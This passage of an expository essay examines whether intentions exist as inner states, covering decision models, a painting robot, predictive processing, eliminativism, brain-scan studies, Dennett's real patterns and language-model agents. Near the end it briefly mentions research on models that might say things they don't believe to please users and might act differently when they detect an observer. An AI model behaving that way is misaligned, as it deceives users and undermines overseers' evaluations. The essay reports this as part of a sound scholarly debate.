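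Even if the accumulator model is right, crossing the threshold gives Ana at most a proximal intention. Schurger and colleagues compare the crossing to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, because the movement follows within a fraction of a second unless something stops it. The model includes no state that would last from lunch until half past five.

### Keeping the winner in place

The network still needs a state that maintains itself. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* suggests one way a threshold could provide it. Its model of spontaneous movement is like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, where the ridge between them acts as the threshold. Noise can push the ball over the ridge, and the ball then stays in the new valley without a further push. Each valley floor is an attractor, a state that a system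 returns to after small disturbances.

Competing groups of neurons can create such a landscape. Let *y*₁ be the activity of a group that favours the bus, and *y*₂ the activity of a group that favours telephoning. Each group receives input (*I*₁ or *I*₂), loses activity at a rate *k*, and inhibits the other with strength *w*. Leaving the noise aside, as Bogacz and colleagues write it,

d*y*₁/d*t* = −*k y*₁ − *w y*₂ + *I*₁

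d*y*₂/d*t* = −*k y*₂ − *w y*₁ + *I*₂.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives an equation for the bus's lead, *D* = *y*₁ − *y*₂:

d*D*/d*t* = (*w* − *k*) *D* + (*I*₁ − *I*₂).

When inhibition equals the leak, the first term vanishes and the lead follows the drift-diffusion equation, with *I*₁ − *I*₂ as the drift. When inhibition is stronger than the leak, any lead amplifies itself. In a more realistic model by Xiao-Jing Wang, each group also excites itself, so it can stay active after the input ends.

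A single unit is enough to show how this works. Suppose a unit stands for taking the 14, and its activation *u* changes according to

τ d*u*/d*t* = −*u* − 2 + *s* + 3*f*(*u*),

where τ sets the speed, *s* is the input, and *f*(*u*) is 1 when *u* is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The unit rests at −2, and once it passes 0 it gives itself a boost of 3.

| Event | Input *s* | *u* settles at | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
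| Before the news | 0 | −2 | Off |
| Ana hears about her brother and thinks of the 14 | 2.5 | 3.5 | On |
| She goes back to work | 0 | 1 | On |
| She starts to feel tired | −0.5 | 0.5 | On |
| She hears that the ward is closed to visitors | −1.5 | −3.5 | Off |
| She thinks about something else | 0 | −2 | Off |

With an input of 0, the unit is on in the third row and off in the first and last, so its state depends on its history as well as its present input. An input of 1.5 at lunchtime would have been too weak to switch it on, but once on, it stays on with no input or under mild opposition. Strong opposition still switches it off. This is a crude version of the stability that Bratman requires, and the unit achieves it without reasoning about whether to reconsider.

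The same mechanism would stop Ana from turning round on her way to one of the two bookshops. Once the state for that shop sustains itself, only a large fluctuation can dislodge it. The state that keeps her walking is then additional to her present desire for either shop, which fits Bratman's view better than Sinhababu's.

### A robot that paints

Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, built a simulated robot whose desires, beliefs and intentions are all patterns of activity of this kind. They describe many of these patterns as activity *u*(*p*, *t*) over a field, where *p* is a position along some dimension, such as colour or place. Its equation extends the one for a single unit:

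τ ∂*u*(*p*, *t*)/∂*t* = −*u*(*p*, *t*) + *h* + Σ *sᵢ*(*p*, *t*) + ∫ ω(*p* − *p*′) σ(*u*(*p*′, *t*)) d*p*′.

The resting level *h* and the inputs *sᵢ* have the same roles as before. The integral adds up the influence of every other point in the field, and σ limits that influence mostly to points near or above the threshold. Close neighbours excite each other and distant points inhibit each other, so activity gathers into a localised peak. In many of the robot's fields, only one peak can form at a time. For example, a peak at the right-hand end of the driving field sends the robot to the corresponding place.

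The robot is a vehicle with a camera and an arm. It drives along a row of tall paint buckets and small cubes that serve as canvases, and it learns by experiment the arbitrary rules that determine which colour each paint produces on each canvas. Tekülve and Schöner label its states with terms from the philosopher John Searle, who distinguished prior intentions from intentions-in-action, roughly as this field distinguishes distal from proximal intentions.

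- A **desire** is activity at the colour that the robot is to produce.
- A **belief** is a unit with learned connections to three colours, one each for the paint, the canvas and the result.
- A **prior intention** is an intention to act that a second unit holds back until some condition is met.
- An **intention-in-action** is activity that directly drives a movement or a search.

*Neural dynamic concepts for intentional systems* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2019) describes an earlier version of the model and gives the example of a belief that red paint on a blue canvas produces yellow. When the desired colour is yellow, activity spreads to all the belief units connected to a yellow result. These units inhibit one another until only one remains active, usually the one that best matches the colours already active. If the red-on-blue belief wins, it activates red as the paint and blue as the canvas,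 and the robot looks for them. If the canvas then turns some other colour, a mismatch signal switches the belief off and a new unit learns the correct rule from that one experience.

This is very close to Aristotle's syllogism of the good and the possible. The colour yellow is the end, the belief supplies the means, and together they cause a search for red paint. No part of the robot contains the sentence "so I should get red paint". Many units compete in parallel at each stage, but over a longer stretch of time the robot goes through steps in order, activating a belief, collecting the paint and then applying it.

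An intention must also end at the right time. Each of the robot's intentions therefore has a partner that represents its condition of satisfaction, the state of the world that would fulfil it. When the robot drives to a bucket, this happens:

1. A peak forms at the bucket's remembered position and starts the wheels.
2. The peak also sends some activity to the same position in a second field, which compares the goal with where the robot is. This activity is too weak to form a peak alone.
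3. The robot arrives, and its sense of its own position adds activity at that point. The two inputs together form a peak.
4. This second peak inhibits the intention, which switches off.
5. Without the intention's support, the second peak fades too, and the robot is ready for its next action.

A separate signal, the condition of dissatisfaction, indicates failure. In one run, the robot had collected its paint but had no canvas of the right colour in memory, so its attempt to recall one failed. The condition of dissatisfaction ended that attempt and started a search. The first object of the right colour was a bucket, so the robot kept searching until it found a canvas and painted it.

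The robot's intentions end on success or failure, much like Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, although a failed memory search is much weaker evidence of impossibility than a proof. The robot also changes its means while keeping its end, as the planning theory requires. It does less well on the rest of Bratman's list. Its designers fixed the order of collecting and applying, it has no future plans that its current plan could conflict with, and Tekülve and Schöner call its goals "entirely trivial and static". They also describe their treatment of prior intentions as somewhat rudimentary. Most of its units and peaks each stand for one thing, so the robot doesn't show that a network with distributed representations can do the same. The idea of an attractor allows for this, since a stable state can be a pattern over a whole network, but philosophers dispute whether such a pattern would still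 leave an identifiable intention.

### Planning by assuming success

An agent that has to invent its own plans needs some way to compare them. In one approach, planning as inference, the agent assumes that it has succeeded and works out which action it probably took.

Suppose Ana succeeds if she reaches the hospital before visiting ends at eight. She already takes the 14 bus home, so habit gives the bus a starting probability of 0.5, while the train and walking start at 0.25 each. Bayes' rule multiplies each option's starting probability by its chance of success, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to 1.

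| Option | Starting probability | Chance of success | Product | Probability, given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.70 |
| Train | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.26 |
| Walk | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.575 | 1.00 |

A network can compute the rows in parallel, and the same method works for long sequences of actions. But the probabilities in the last column aren't an intention. Someone whose state of mind is 70 per cent bus, 26 per cent train and 4 per cent walking hasn't yet settled how to travel, so she can't tell her brother how to expect her. The system still has to take the most probable option or draw one at random, and then stick to it. An accumulator or a self-sustaining peak could do this last part.

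The assumption of success is also strange in a calculation about probabilities. Ana doesn't believe that she has arrived, but the calculation treats her arrival as if it were evidence because she wants it to be true.

### Does prediction leave room for desire?

Some theorists would say that wanting and believing are not really different. On predictive processing theories, the brain continually predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors in its predictions. It can do this by revising a wrong prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. To raise an arm, it predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. Andy Clark argues that desires are predictions of this sort, about what the agent would observe if it acted. If he is right, there are no separate desires for an intention to come from.

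Critics reply that a creature that only wanted to avoid prediction errors would stay in a dark room, where little is hard to predict. Defenders answer that living things stubbornly predict a full stomach and a healthy temperature, and these predictions would soon fail in a dark room. Colin Klein objects that the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can make someone get up and drink only if it resists revision. Otherwise, a long wait without water would teach her that she doesn't drink when thirsty. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she ought to revise the prediction at once. A theory with separate desires handles this easily, because she can stop wanting the water without changing her other beliefs.

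Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that the two sides have been discussing two different theories. The one with stubborn predictions really does abandon desires. A newer one, which dates from work by Karl Friston and colleagues in 2015, scores possible courses of action by their *expected free energy*:

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk.

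Roughly, a course of action has low ambiguity if it would reduce the agent's uncertainty, and low risk if it would bring about outcomes the agent prefers. The agent is most likely to follow the course with the lowest total of the two. Friston and colleagues describe the preferred outcomes as prior beliefs, but the standard models store them separately from the agent's beliefs about how the world works and don't update the two together. In Junker and colleagues' example, an agent prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue world. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. A state that steers action and doesn't change in response to contrary evidence has the functional role of a desire, whatever modellers call it.

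Storing preferences separately from expectations isn't enough to make them function as desires, as Junker and colleagues point out. Noor Sajid and colleagues built agents that learn to prefer whatever they observe most often. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating spaghetti for the rest of its life. It can hardly come to want one thing while expecting another, so its preferences no longer function as desires distinct from its expectations.

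Friston's more general principle is that every system that persists appears to minimise free energy. Some of its supporters conclude that there are no goals or desires in nature, but this follows only if the principle describes the mechanism inside the system. If it means only that any lasting system *can* be described as minimising free energy, it applies to oil drops as well as to people, and it leaves open whether people have desires.

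Neither version contains an obvious intention. In the newer one, the selected course of action is a natural candidate. Junker and colleagues note that this would make intentions reducible to beliefs and desires, and they leave open whether that is right. They also doubt that a mind made only of predictions could choose between two equally good options. They argue that noise couldn't break the tie, because the options would then no longer be equal. That argument may hold for a theory in which noise could act only by altering the predictions themselves, but it doesn't apply to an accumulator. With a drift of 0, the options remain equally valued throughout, and noise changes only the running total that determines which one wins.

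### Carrying out a derivation, or doing without one

A parallel network might derive intentions from desires and beliefs even if no single unit does the reasoning, just as a calculator adds 7 and 5 though no single transistor does the sum. Some of the network's states would fill the roles of desire and belief, and their effects on each other would implement the derivation. Alternatively, the network might go straight from situations to actions, with no states that separately represent its goals and how to achieve them. Its behaviour could still be described in terms of desires and beliefs, but the description would summarise what the network does without identifying the causes.

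The painting robot carries out a derivation because its designers gave it states for ends and means. It shows that a parallel network can work this way, but it is not evidence about whether brains do. An accumulator fits either account. Its drift could come from the forces that Sinhababu attributes to Ana's desires and beliefs, in which case the accumulator would make his comparison with some noise added. But the drift could equally come from a habit, built up by past rewards, that involves no belief about where the bus goes.

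A model's good fit to someone's choices can't settle whether those choices came from practical reasoning. Bogacz and colleagues compared six models of decision-making, some with one accumulator and some with several competing populations, and showed that all but one reduce to the drift-diffusion model under the right conditions. *Reward-driven changes in striatal pathway competition shape evidence evaluation in decision-making* reports a simulation of a brain network in which reward alters the connections, and fits a drift-diffusion model to the network's choices. The network description and the drift-diffusion description can both be true of one system, and neither shows whether anything in the system plays the role of a belief.

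Changing one thing at a time, as with the journey-planning network and the 14's route, would be more informative. Suppose two robots have both learned to put red paint on blue canvases to get yellow. One has a separate goal and a separate belief about the paint, like Tekülve and Schöner's robot. The other has only a habit strengthened by rewards. An experimenter then changes the paint so that red on blue gives green, and lets both robots see this once.

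| Next task | Robot with a goal and a belief | Robot with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Make yellow | Looks for another way | Keeps using red on blue until the lack of reward weakens the habit |
| Make green | Uses red on blue at once | Has to learn this from new rewards |

The second task is the better test, since the robot with a belief can succeed at it without ever having been rewarded for making green. An experimenter could also intervene directly on the network, for example by switching off one belief, which should remove only the routes that depend on it and leave the goal unchanged. If every intervention altered the network's ends and means together, that would count in favour of replacement. A system might also pass in one kind of task and fail in another, as people probably do when they take their usual way home on a day when they meant to go somewhere else.

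The recordings from monkeys and the scalp recordings of people about to move don't include a test like this. They are evidence about how a brain stops weighing options and commits to one, and they would look much the same whether the weights came from beliefs and desires or from habit.

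## The view that distributed processing leaves no inner state to call an intention

An engineer can point to the unit or peak that serves as the painting robot's intention. That is much harder in a network with distributed representations, where each unit helps represent many contents. Some philosophers and neuroscientists conclude that such a network has no separate states for words like "belief" and "intention" to name. If this is true of brains or language models, they have no intentions, so there is little point in asking whether their intentions come from reasoning.

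### A network that stores sixteen answers together

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give the best-known version of this argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Connectionism is the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, and eliminativism is the view that beliefs, desires and similar mental states don't exist. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls theirs the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism.

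Ramsey and colleagues begin with a case like Davidson's man at the gym, who had two reasons to exercise but acted on only one. Alice wanted to go to her office both to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant, and most people would allow that only the second desire took her there that day. People also assume that attitudes can come and go one at a time. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity, which requires attitudes to be separate states, each with its own content and effects.

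To show what a memory without modularity would be like, Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network, Network A, to tell ten true statements from six false ones. They coded each statement as sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature.

| Statement | Code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 00001111 | True |
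| Cats have gills | 11001100 00000011 | False |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 11001000 | True |

The sixteen digits go into sixteen input units. These connect to four hidden units, which connect to a single output unit. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. Everything the network had learned was then stored in 73 numbers: 64 weights into the hidden units, 4 into the output unit, and 5 biases, which are constants added to a unit's sum.

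Each answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number contributes to many answers. So, they argue, it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur helped the network to answer a question about cats. They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its numbers differed from Network A's in many places, and no part of it held the extra fact. Countless other networks could store the fact that dogs have fur without sharing any feature that a connectionist could describe.

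If human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Ramsey and colleagues extend the conclusion to the other attitudes, so it would cover Ana's intention too. The 14 passes both the hospital and her home, so she has two possible reasons to board it. In a mind like Network A, nothing would make it true that she boarded for one reason and not the other.

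They don't claim that human memory works like this, and they note that critics of connectionism could argue in reverse that such models are false because beliefs exist. The argument also holds only if the network models thinking itself. If it models only the wiring that carries out some more orderly process, that process could still contain beliefs.

### Separate states in shared units

Network A is a toy model, as its makers admit, but it does generalise. It correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though it had been trained on neither. A more serious objection is that a network might store its facts separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence without affecting the others. Ramsey and colleagues accept that discovering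 such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to their critics to find one.

Suppose two units encode Ana's plans. A plan to take the bus adds 1 to the activity of each unit. A plan to buy grapes adds 1 to the activity of the first unit and subtracts 1 from that of the second.

| Ana's plans | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
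| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grapes | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both units take part in both plans, and when Ana has both plans the second unit is at 0, as if it played no part in either. But half the sum of the units always gives the bus plan, and half the difference gives the grapes plan. Later units could respond to one plan and not the other, and an experimenter could delete the bus plan by subtracting 1 from each unit. Contents can therefore share all their units and still have separate effects. Ramsey and colleagues aim their argument at networks in which nobody can isolate the individual contents, but not every distributed network is like that.

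Trained networks sometimes do have codes of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Li and colleagues then trained probes, small programs that predict something from a network's internal activity alone, to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that experiments on language models have found this dependence.

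Ramsey and colleagues object to identifying beliefs with patterns of activity. People have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas Network A shows a given pattern only while someone is feeding it the relevant statement, and shows only one pattern at a time. They also object to identifying the belief with a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. All the dispositions rest on the same weights, so one of them can't act while the others stay idle, whereas Alice's desire to send emails could.

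This reply has less force against intentions. Ana formed her plan by lunchtime, not through years of learning, and it will be gone by tonight. Current activity is a natural place for such a state, provided the state can last while she works on other things. Activity passes straight through Network A, so that network can't hold anything over time. Feedback lets a network keep a state active, as the self-sustaining unit did after Ana went back to work. In a language model, attention lets each step draw on what the model computed earlier. Having only one pattern at a time isn't a problem either, because one pattern can carry several plans, as it does with the bus and the grapes.

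Even if no such code existed, it wouldn't follow that there are no intentions. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. William Lycan thinks that people could likewise be wrong about much of what they say about beliefs and still be talking about something real. Ramsey and colleagues reply that, on a view this liberal, phlogiston would exist too, since one could say that chemists had been talking about oxygen and were merely mistaken about it. They concede that no rule decides such cases, so the verdict is a judgement call. For intentions, the judgement depends on which parts of the ordinary conception matter most. Ana's brother relies on her keeping to her plan, and it doesn't matter to him whether her brain stores that plan separately.

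### Looking for intentions in the brain

Uithol, Burnston and Haselager (2014), in *Why we may not find intentions in the brain*, reach a similar conclusion from neuroscience. They criticise the view that intentions are discrete and independent of context. A discrete intention has a definite content, keeps that content until the action is over, and plays its own identifiable part in causing the action. If intentions are also independent of context, someone's intention to grasp an apple is the same today as last week, whatever the apple's colour or the room she is in. Neuroscientists looking for such states have reported intentions to move in one part of the frontal cortex, intentions to add or subtract in another, and intentions to speak in Broca's area, which helps to produce speech. They might have expected to find all of these in one place.

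Long-range plans are most likely held in the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is active when people put one task on hold, do another and then return to the first. Uithol and colleagues argue that activity there changes too much to be an intention in this sense. In one experiment, Joaquín Fuster's group taught monkeys to press a certain colour on a touch screen after hearing a certain tone, and recorded from more than 300 neurons. Many became more active between the tone and the colours, as expected if they stored an instruction such as "press red". But their activity kept varying during the trial, and different neurons fired at different stages. Human brain scans suggest that the front of this region also responds to perceptual context, especially to relations, such as whether a verbal cue and a spatial cue coincide.

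Schurger and Uithol (2015), in *Nowhere and Everywhere*, imagine playing backwards a complete recording of someone's nervous system as she grasps an object. If her intention is a neural event, that event should cause the grasp and be present whenever she has that intention. But tracing the signals back from the muscle doesn't converge on such an event. At least four areas of cortex send signals directly to the spinal cord, those areas receive signals from each other and from many more, and the paths keep spreading out. The same neurons may not even have the same effect each time. Vogelstein and colleagues activated chosen neurons in 37,780 fruit fly larvae, and found that the same neurons didn't always produce the same behaviour, even in the same larva. Schurger and Uithol conclude that an action emerges from many interacting processes, perhaps including feedback from the muscles.

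This evidence counts against intentions that have a fixed location and a fixed pattern, but functionalists never required either. Ana's plan could involve one pattern of activity at lunch and another at four o'clock, as long as the first led to the second and each would keep out rival plans and send her to the bus stop. Its content can change too, since plans, on Bratman's account, are partial, and Ana fills hers in during the afternoon. To rule out intentions of this kind, one would have to show that nothing about what the activity does stays constant, and recordings of changing neurons don't show that. Uithol and colleagues themselves want neuroscientists to explain how states "stable enough to plan and control action" arise in such a changing system, which is close to asking how it realises intentions. Schurger and Uithol limit their argument to immediate actions and call it an open question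 whether future actions rely on representations of intentions, so their argument doesn't apply to Ana's plan for the afternoon.

### What brain scans can predict

Researchers who think that the brain does contain intentions often cite two experiments with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) let people choose secretly whether to add or subtract two numbers. The numbers appeared only after a delay, so until then the participants had a plan but nothing to calculate. A pattern-recognition program used activity near the front of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, to identify the choice. It was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Once people began to calculate, an area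 further back became more informative.

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) had people press a left or right button at a moment of their choosing and report when they had decided. Up to ten seconds before the reported decision, activity in prefrontal and parietal cortex carried information about which button they would press. Schurger and Uithol describe the predictions as better than chance but far from perfect. According to The Psychologist, activity in another area predicted the timing of people's movements up to five seconds before they consciously decided to move.

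These results bear on different stages of an intention. Haynes's participants had already chosen, so the scans presumably show something about a distal intention like Ana's at three o'clock. Soon and colleagues made their predictions from activity before people thought they had chosen, when there may have been no intention yet. A program that correctly predicts 60 button presses out of 100 could get that score in two ways. The brain may have settled all 100 by then, with the scans too blurred to show it, or the scans may clearly show a slight leaning that later events overturn in 40 cases. Schurger and Uithol favour the second explanation, on which earlier activity biases a decision without being the decision. In a statement carried by the news service idw, the researchers said that they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse what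 it has prepared.

Uithol and colleagues accept the 71 per cent figure but not the inference to a discrete intention. Any two options will probably make some difference to brain activity, and the experiment excluded the changes of context that might have made one intention look different on different occasions. A better test would train the program in one setting and try it in another, for example where people have a different reason to choose addition. Researchers would also need to show that altering the activity made people subtract instead. fMRI is too slow to help much with the causes of immediate actions, because one scan of the whole brain takes about two seconds. Still, the result is good evidence that something in the brain differs between people who plan to add and people who plan to subtract, before they have any numbers to work with. It doesn't amount to reading minds, and Live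 Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions* reports Haynes's own warning that researchers must first record people thinking several different kinds of thought.

### One word for several kinds of state

Burnston, who co-wrote the 2014 paper with Uithol and Haselager, doesn't want people to stop explaining actions by intentions. In *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, Burnston asks what such explanations commit people to. People might use "intention" to name whatever turns out to produce the action, or they might mean a particular mechanism, in which case they should give up the word if that mechanism doesn't exist.

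Philosophers of psychology usually describe a mechanism in which a reasoning system produces an abstract intention and a motor system carries it out. This account is incomplete because an intention to grasp the ice cream doesn't specify whether the hand should close on a cone or a bowl. Burnston starts instead from event files, which are learned links between an action and what a person perceives as its result. In experiments, people first perform an action, such as pulling a lever, that produces a noise. When the noise later serves as a signal to act, they respond faster if it calls for the action that used to produce it than if it calls for a different one.

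On Burnston's account, the objects around a person activate several possible actions at once, along with their expected results, and these compete until one wins. People who have to start reaching before they know which of several targets is correct first move towards the average of the targets' positions, as if preparing several movements at once. Words and stated reasons can bias the competition but don't determine its outcome. Planning also requires mental images and learned sequences. Someone choosing breakfast might picture oatmeal and eggs, and if the oatmeal wins, its image prompts the actions needed to get it, starting with opening the pantry door. The account also allows for something like commitment, because people become less sensitive to new information once they have decided, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment with moving dots.

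So a person who explains Ana's journey by her intention might be referring to an event file, an image of the ward or a sentence Ana said to herself. Burnston thinks that any of these could be correct, and that some explanations in terms of intentions aren't causal. He asks only that philosophers stop treating the three as one kind of state and say which they mean.

This is a sensible response to the evidence, but the states may have more in common than Burnston allows. An image of the ward and a silent sentence could each make Ana turn down a lift at four o'clock and look for another bus if the company cancelled the 14. On Bratman's theory, they would be the same kind of state because they have those effects. Scientists would still have to study how each one works, as they do with petrol and electric engines, although both drive cars.

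### Commitment without an inner state

Kalis (2019), in *No Intentions in the Brain*, accepts the neuroscience but draws a more radical conclusion from it. She thinks the idea that an intention is a discrete inner cause comes from philosophers and cognitive scientists, and that ordinary speakers needn't share it. Following Wittgenstein, she holds that people talk about intentions to commit themselves and to hold others to their commitments. When Ana tells her brother "I'm coming after work", he can expect her and reproach her if she doesn't come. People also talk about intentions to assign blame. Joshua Knobe found that people say someone intended a side effect that harmed the environment, but not one that helped it.

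If intentions were mental events, one might expect people to describe them as they describe other events. Gilbert Ryle remarked that nobody reports having performed "five quick and easy volitions" before lunch. Richard Scheer adds that nobody says Charles's intention to go to a party was twice as strong as his wife's, or that he had it from five until eight. Scheer's point about duration is doubtful, since Ana could say that she intended to visit until she heard that the ward was closed.

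Kalis still has to say what makes it true that Charles intends to go to the party, and her answer is a pattern spread over time. He makes preparations, keeps the evening free, looks forward to it, and can answer when someone asks whether he has bought a present. None of these is essential. He might accept another invitation for that evening because he looked at the wrong date, and still intend to go to the party. If he keeps saying that he will go but prepares nothing and keeps forgetting about it, there may be no fact about whether he intends to. The pattern exists whether or not anyone recognises it, so Charles can be wrong about his own intentions. Because it includes what he says and does over days, nobody should expect to find it in his brain. The law also treats intent functionally, since courts infer it from what people said, did and prepared without asking which neurons were active.

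Kalis goes further and denies that the intention *is* the pattern. She holds that the person causes the action, and that the intention isn't a state of any kind and causes nothing. She admits that this replaces one contested kind of causation with another. Her view also explains Ana's afternoon poorly. Something about Ana must account for her turning down a lift today that she would have accepted yesterday, and saying that Ana turned it down doesn't identify what that is.

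Short-lived intentions are also a problem for the view that an intention is a pattern that unfolds over time. Suppose Ana decides at three o'clock to visit her brother, and a minute later she hears that the ward is closed. For that minute she seems to have intended to go, although almost none of the pattern had time to appear. Wittgensteinians can point to her past, such as her earlier visits, but much of her past would have been the same if she hadn't yet decided.

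### An intention as a real pattern

Daniel Dennett also thinks that intentions are patterns, but he counts these patterns as causes. People detect them by a method he calls the intentional stance. An observer assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants. Someone playing against a chess computer does this when she expects it to protect its queen, even if she knows nothing about its program. As an interpretationist, Dennett credits a system with beliefs, desires and intentions if such predictions reliably succeed.

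In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explains why such a pattern doesn't exist only in the observer's mind. A pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail. For example, "01 fifty times" describes a string of a hundred digits in a few characters, whereas a random string has no such shortcut. A few wrong digits don't destroy the pattern, because the description can list them as exceptions. Similarly, a colleague who knows that Ana intends to be with her brother by six can predict that she will refuse a late meeting, leave promptly and look for another bus if the 14 doesn't come. A description of all her movements would be enormously longer. If she walks to the wrong stop, that is an exception and doesn't destroy the pattern.

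Norton Nelkin objected that he had no idea what visible pattern of bodily movements could constitute believing that Clinton is President. Intentions are easier to match to a pattern because they are more closely tied to particular conduct. But at three o'clock Ana is typing like everyone else in the office, so the pattern has to include what she would do if someone offered her a lift or cancelled the bus. Similarly, Alice's two desires both predict a trip to the office, so to tell which one moved her, an observer would have to consider whether she would still have gone if the research assistant had been somewhere else. If she would have, Dennett may have to say that there is no further fact about which desire moved her, although Ramsey and colleagues think that people ordinarily assume there is one.

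### Do language models behave consistently enough?

On Dennett's view, a language model could have intentions even if nobody could ever disentangle its weights, as long as its behaviour is organised enough. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models meet this condition. They argue that a human who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires, in reply to the worry that a system that only produces text cannot act. Some models also control machines. Google's PaLM-E, for instance, can use a robotic arm to pick out a bag of potato chips from other objects on a counter.

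They first look for evidence of planning in games. Mei and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. The version they call ChatGPT-3 made higher offers if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as responder if it had already been the proposer. Earlier rounds therefore affect later ones, but this is thin evidence of a plan. Coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs, provide better evidence. They divide a request into smaller tasks, often write out a plan, run tests and try something else when a test fails. Someone who assumes that such an agent intends to get the program working can predict much of what it does without knowing which tokens it will produce.

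Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. The agent's goal comes from the user, and the agents they describe start each session with no memory of the last. Neither fact seems to rule out intentions. Ana's manager gives her many of her goals, and she still intends to meet them. An intention needs to last only as long as the plan it belongs to, and engineers can give an agent notes to read at the start of each session.

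The more serious doubt is that a model's behaviour may be too unstable to count as intentional. Training, standing instructions and the user's request all shape what a model does, with no clear order of priority, and a small change in wording can change its behaviour a great deal. If an agent pursues a goal under one wording but drops it under another with the same meaning, the short description of its behaviour no longer fits, and there is no pattern that Dennett would call an intention.

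They suggest two answers. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent, so one wants to win at chess and has no interest in the poem another is writing. This would explain differences between conversations, but the chess player would still have to keep its aim throughout its own game. Or perhaps all the conversations serve one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and the apparent changes come from the model saying things it doesn't believe. This second answer could explain too much, because almost any reply might please somebody. Positing such a goal is useful only if it helps us predict which replies the model will give.

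Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for experiments on how a model's strategies hold up as the prompts change. In a simple version, an experimenter could ask a travel-planning agent to get Ana to the hospital by six, using twenty different wordings. The experimenter would cancel the 14 partway through each run. The behaviour would have the kind of pattern that Dennett requires if the agent found another route every time, but not if it did so only when the request contained the word "urgent".

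### Why a look inside is not enough

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists, who require inner states with the right role, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are less hopeful. Researchers usually label an inner state a belief, desire or intention by checking which attitude's list of functions it matches. Friedman and Duede object that a state may match more than one description. A probe that seems to detect what a model treats as true might instead be detecting what experts widely believe. Or the model might only *accept* a statement, in Bratman's sense of treating it as good enough to act on, as a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Practical stakes can change what a person accepts but shouldn't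 change what she believes, so to tell acceptance from belief, researchers have to change the stakes and observe what the system does.

Commitment raises the same difficulty. Williams, in his survey of language models, treats the continuing influence of unselected options on a model's output as evidence against commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people who are committed to a plan often keep a Plan B, and let it affect how they carry out Plan A. Ana might choose the 14 over an equally fast bus because it passes the railway station, where she could catch a train if the traffic were bad. She gets on the bus, stays on it while it is moving, and takes the train only if it gets stuck, so a neuroscientist who found activity related to the train would be wrong to infer that she hadn't made up her mind.

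Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience to show how behaviour can guide the search for mechanisms. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers at first studied them by applying electrical signals across the whole fish. They had to watch the fish catch prey to learn that such broad signals mainly serve communication, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the training, the standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use.

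Behaviour can mislead too. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects an observer. Two systems might also behave alike in every situation tested and still work differently, like the two painting robots before the paint changed. Friedman and Duede therefore still see a use for looking inside a system, guided by its behaviour. Suppose researchers found an inner state that stayed active while an agent kept to a plan, and removing it made the agent abandon the plan across many different prompts and tools. That would be strong evidence of an intention, even if the state were spread over thousands of units that also did other work.

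## What has been found inside language models that resembles an intention

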